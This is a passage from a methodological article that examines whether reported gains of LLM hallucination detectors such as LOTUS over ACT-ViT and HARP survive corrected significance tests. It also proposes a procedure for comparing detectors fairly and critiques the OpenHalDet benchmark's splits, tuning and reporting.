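| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 5.04 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.1 to 10.0 |
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 2.38 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −1.3 to 6.0 |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.8 to 4.0 |
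| LLaMA, TriviaQA | −3.11 | −18.0 | −11.0 | −3.9 to −2.3 |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 3.06 | 3.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 to 6.9 |

LOTUS leads in six settings. Four of these leads pass the ordinary test, but only the one on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen passes the corrected test, with a statistic of 2.83 against a threshold of 2.78. ACT-ViT's two leads, both on TriviaQA, pass the corrected test easily, even though one is only 1.08 points, because TriviaQA has thousands of training questions and its results barely change between splits. Error bars would have misled a reader here too. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, the error bars for LOTUS and ACT-ViT, drawn one standard deviation either side of the mean, don't overlap, yet LOTUS's lead fails the corrected test.

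The one lead that passes the test is fragile. If Sharma and colleagues calculated the standard deviations by dividing by five, the default in some software, instead of four, $t$ falls to 2.5. If ACT-ViT gets its released default of 100 token positions instead of 20, the lead shrinks to 3.8 points and $t$ to 2.1. Chance could also produce one narrow pass, since eight independent tests of equally good detectors would give at least one false positive about a third of the time.

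The ratio of 1/3 is also probably too small for these data. Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that each split redraws the whole test set, but Sharma and colleagues put the questions that the model always got wrong into every test set. The ratio of 1/3 counts only the redrawn questions. Counting every test question raises the ratio for Qwen to about 0.64 on TruthfulQA, 0.94 on TyDiQA-GP, 1.1 on TriviaQA and 12 on NQ-Open. LOTUS's $t$ on TyDiQA-GP then falls to 1.9, while ACT-ViT's lead on TriviaQA still passes the test, with a $t$ of 3.2. Neither way of counting is exactly right, because the formula was not designed for partly fixed test sets.

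However, assuming zero correlation probably makes the test too strict, because the two detectors shared their splits. With the ratio of 1/3, the TruthfulQA lead with Qwen would pass at a correlation of only 0.21, and the TyDiQA-GP lead with LLaMA would pass at 0.35. The other three failing leads would still fail with perfect correlation. Publishing the five differences for each setting would make it unnecessary to guess the correlation.

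A lead that fails the test may still be real. The interval for NQ-Open with Qwen runs from about −16 to 16 points, so the comparison gives almost no evidence about which detector is better there. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, running ten splits instead of five would be enough for the lead to pass, even at zero correlation, if its average and variation stayed the same.

LOTUS beats ACT-ViT on within-question AUROC, which compares only responses to the same question, in three of the four settings that Sharma and colleagues report. The largest lead, 6.2 points on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, has a corrected $t$ of only 2.0, so this comparison doesn't strengthen the case for LOTUS.

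Significance tests also can't detect leakage. Under the answer-level split, where leakage inflates the results, LOTUS leads ACT-ViT in seven of the eight settings, and all seven leads are significant under the corrected test, with $t$ between 3.7 and 12.4.

### LOTUS against HARP

LOTUS's leads over HARP are larger, ranging from 2.2 to 11.6 points under the question-level split. With the same assumptions, the leads in six of the eight settings pass the test, with a corrected $t$ above 3. The corrected $t$ is 2.78 on NQ-Open with Qwen, almost exactly at the threshold. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA it is 2.4, below the threshold, because HARP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 5.4 points there.

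The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it passes the test. The 11.6-point lead on NQ-Open with Qwen is borderline, while the 2.2-point lead on TriviaQA with LLaMA has a $t$ of 5.6. If every test question counts towards the ratio, only two of the four leads with Qwen pass, those on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

HARP may not have used the same splits as LOTUS and ACT-ViT. Sharma and colleagues say in one appendix that all methods used the same training and test questions for each seed, but in a table note in another appendix they say that LOTUS and ACT-ViT share test sets while HARP used splits drawn by its own code. The number of within-question pairs supports the note. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, it ranged from 1,820 to 2,059 per run for LOTUS and ACT-ViT, and from 1,896 to 2,137 for HARP. If HARP did use different splits, there are no paired differences to publish, and the assumption of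 zero correlation is closer to the truth.

### A procedure for comparing detectors

A researcher who wants to know whether a new detector is better can follow these steps:

1. Group the items by whatever they share, such as a question, a person or a document. Every later division of the data, including any cross-validation, should keep each group together.

2. Draw the outer splits before training anything, and save them. Ten is a reasonable number. Every detector must use the same ones, including detectors whose released code draws its own.

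3. Tune every detector afresh inside the training part of each split. Give each one the same labelled examples and let it try the same number of settings. If the new detector needs labels only for tuning, the older ones should get those labels too.

4. Score the test part once with the chosen settings. Anyone who changes the detector after seeing the test results has turned the test data into validation data, and needs new test data.

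5. Save the score, the label and the group of every test item. With these, another researcher can run DeLong's test, resample whole questions, compute within-question AUROC or replace the labels without retraining anything.

6. Report the difference on every split, along with the mean difference and its corrected interval. Add the AUROC of a surface baseline on the same splits and the number of configurations tried, including abandoned ones.

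7. Finish with a dataset that played no part in developing the detector. Choose it at the start and run the whole procedure on it once. Repeated splits can't replace this step, because a researcher who designs a detector around one dataset may fit its quirks, and every split of that dataset contains them.

Song, Li and Liu (2026) report their results similarly in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. Their detector reads a partly written chain of reasoning and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. They split the data by question, repeated the split with different seeds, and reported the average gap between their detector and the best baseline, and the share of splits in which their detector was ahead. One baseline learns from the length of the reasoning and a confidence score, so it partly serves as a surface baseline.

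On 134 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions, the version of the detector that looks for phrases such as self-corrections beat the best standard baseline by 11.0 points. The lead fell to 6.9 points when Song and colleagues added a stronger baseline, a classifier that uses features of the same partial text. They also report that on AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, all four versions of the detector trailed the best baseline by 0.4 to 10.7 points.

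The 11.0-point gain comes from the best of the four versions, so selection bias may have inflated it somewhat, although choosing the best baseline has the opposite effect. The share of splits in which the new detector leads is useful, but it is not a significance test. If five independent runs each had an even chance of favouring either detector, the new one would win all five about 3 per cent of the time. Results from overlapping splits tend to agree, so the new detector would win all five more often if the splits overlapped.

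### The cost of repeated splits

Repeating the whole experiment would take much more compute for detectors that need sampled responses or hidden states, which is the reason Li and colleagues give for using one seed in OpenHalDet. A new split doesn't require generating these again, because a researcher can store them once and divide them in as many ways as they like.

In their timings, processing 100 examples with MIND took 84.3 seconds, including preparing its inputs, but training the detector and scoring the responses took only 0.5 seconds of that. Nine more splits of the same examples would add about five seconds. Most of the detectors that need five extra responses per question took between 434 and 453 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating text. (The table gives only 5.1 seconds for one of them, SAR, which probably leaves out the generation.) Many of these detectors have nothing to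 train, so on a new split the researcher only has to recompute AUROC from stored scores. Training would take longer on samples larger than these, but for a simple probe it would remain a small part of the total.

Larger detectors are harder to retrain on several splits. ACT-ViT trains a three-layer transformer for 15 epochs on every split, but Sharma and colleagues still ran it on five splits for each of two models and four datasets, using a single graphics processor for all their experiments. Fine-tuning a whole language model as a detector could take far more computation. In that case, it is better to train the detector once, use a large test set with DeLong's test or a question-level bootstrap, and say that the interval leaves out the effect of retraining. Running it on three splits is a poor compromise, because the gain would then have to be 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference.

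Researchers with a limited budget should vary the split first, since the choice of test questions is usually the largest source of variation. They can change the initial weights at the same time without adding runs. Next, they should choose the settings again in each split, and then generate new responses, perhaps for only a few hundred questions. Rerunning a detector with new initial weights on a fixed split is often the easiest option, but it should come last because it leaves out most of what could change the result.

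### What OpenHalDet standardises

OpenHalDet already implements much of the procedure. Li and colleagues convert 17 datasets to one format, use the same rules to write the prompts, and generate the responses once for each model and dataset. All detectors receive the same responses, labels and splits, and those that need several responses share five samples. This removes many of the differences that make gains in separate papers hard to compare. The pipeline also stores the responses and hidden states, which are most of what repeated splits would need.

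Li and colleagues use only one split of each dataset, so their results can't show how the differences between detectors vary across splits, or how large a gain has to be to exceed that variation. They compute each interval by resampling the test responses for a single detector, and they say that the intervals should not be read as pairwise significance tests. Their splits keep the proportion of hallucinated responses equal, but they don't mention keeping questions from the same source together, even though SQuAD v2 has several questions about each passage and CoQA has several in each conversation.

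Tuning also differs between detectors. The benchmark's version of HaloScope uses the training labels to choose among up to 15 component counts, two score directions and 17 cut-offs, while SAPLMA uses a fixed network and reads the last layer by default. The ranking of these two detectors therefore reflects the benchmark's choices as well as the methods.

Some of the test sets are too small to support a ranking. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, all 17 reported AUROCs are multiples of 1/128, allowing for rounding. A test set with only 64 pairs of positive and negative responses would produce this pattern, since ties count as half, and 64 pairs could come from as few as eight responses of each kind. SAPLMA scored 95.3 per cent on this dataset and MIND scored 57.8. With the same model, SAPLMA's average over eight question-answering datasets is 5.5 points higher than MIND's, but only 0.9 points higher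 when HotpotQA is excluded.

Using the test set to decide whether a detector's high or low scores indicate hallucination can also inflate its AUROC, especially when the test set is small. Li and colleagues appear to do this for each detector, and none of the AUROCs in their results tables is below 0.50. A detector that is no better than guessing will fall below 0.50 on about half of all test sets, and reversing its scores in those cases makes it look better than guessing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with only 33 test responses for Llama-3.2-3B, such a detector would have an average reported AUROC of about 0.59. Using the training data to make this decision would avoid the problem.

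Publishing a score for every response would also help readers find mistakes. HaloScope's AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B are identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets. That many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so some of the figures were probably copied from one model's results to the other's. With the individual scores, anyone could recompute the AUROCs for both models and correct the table.
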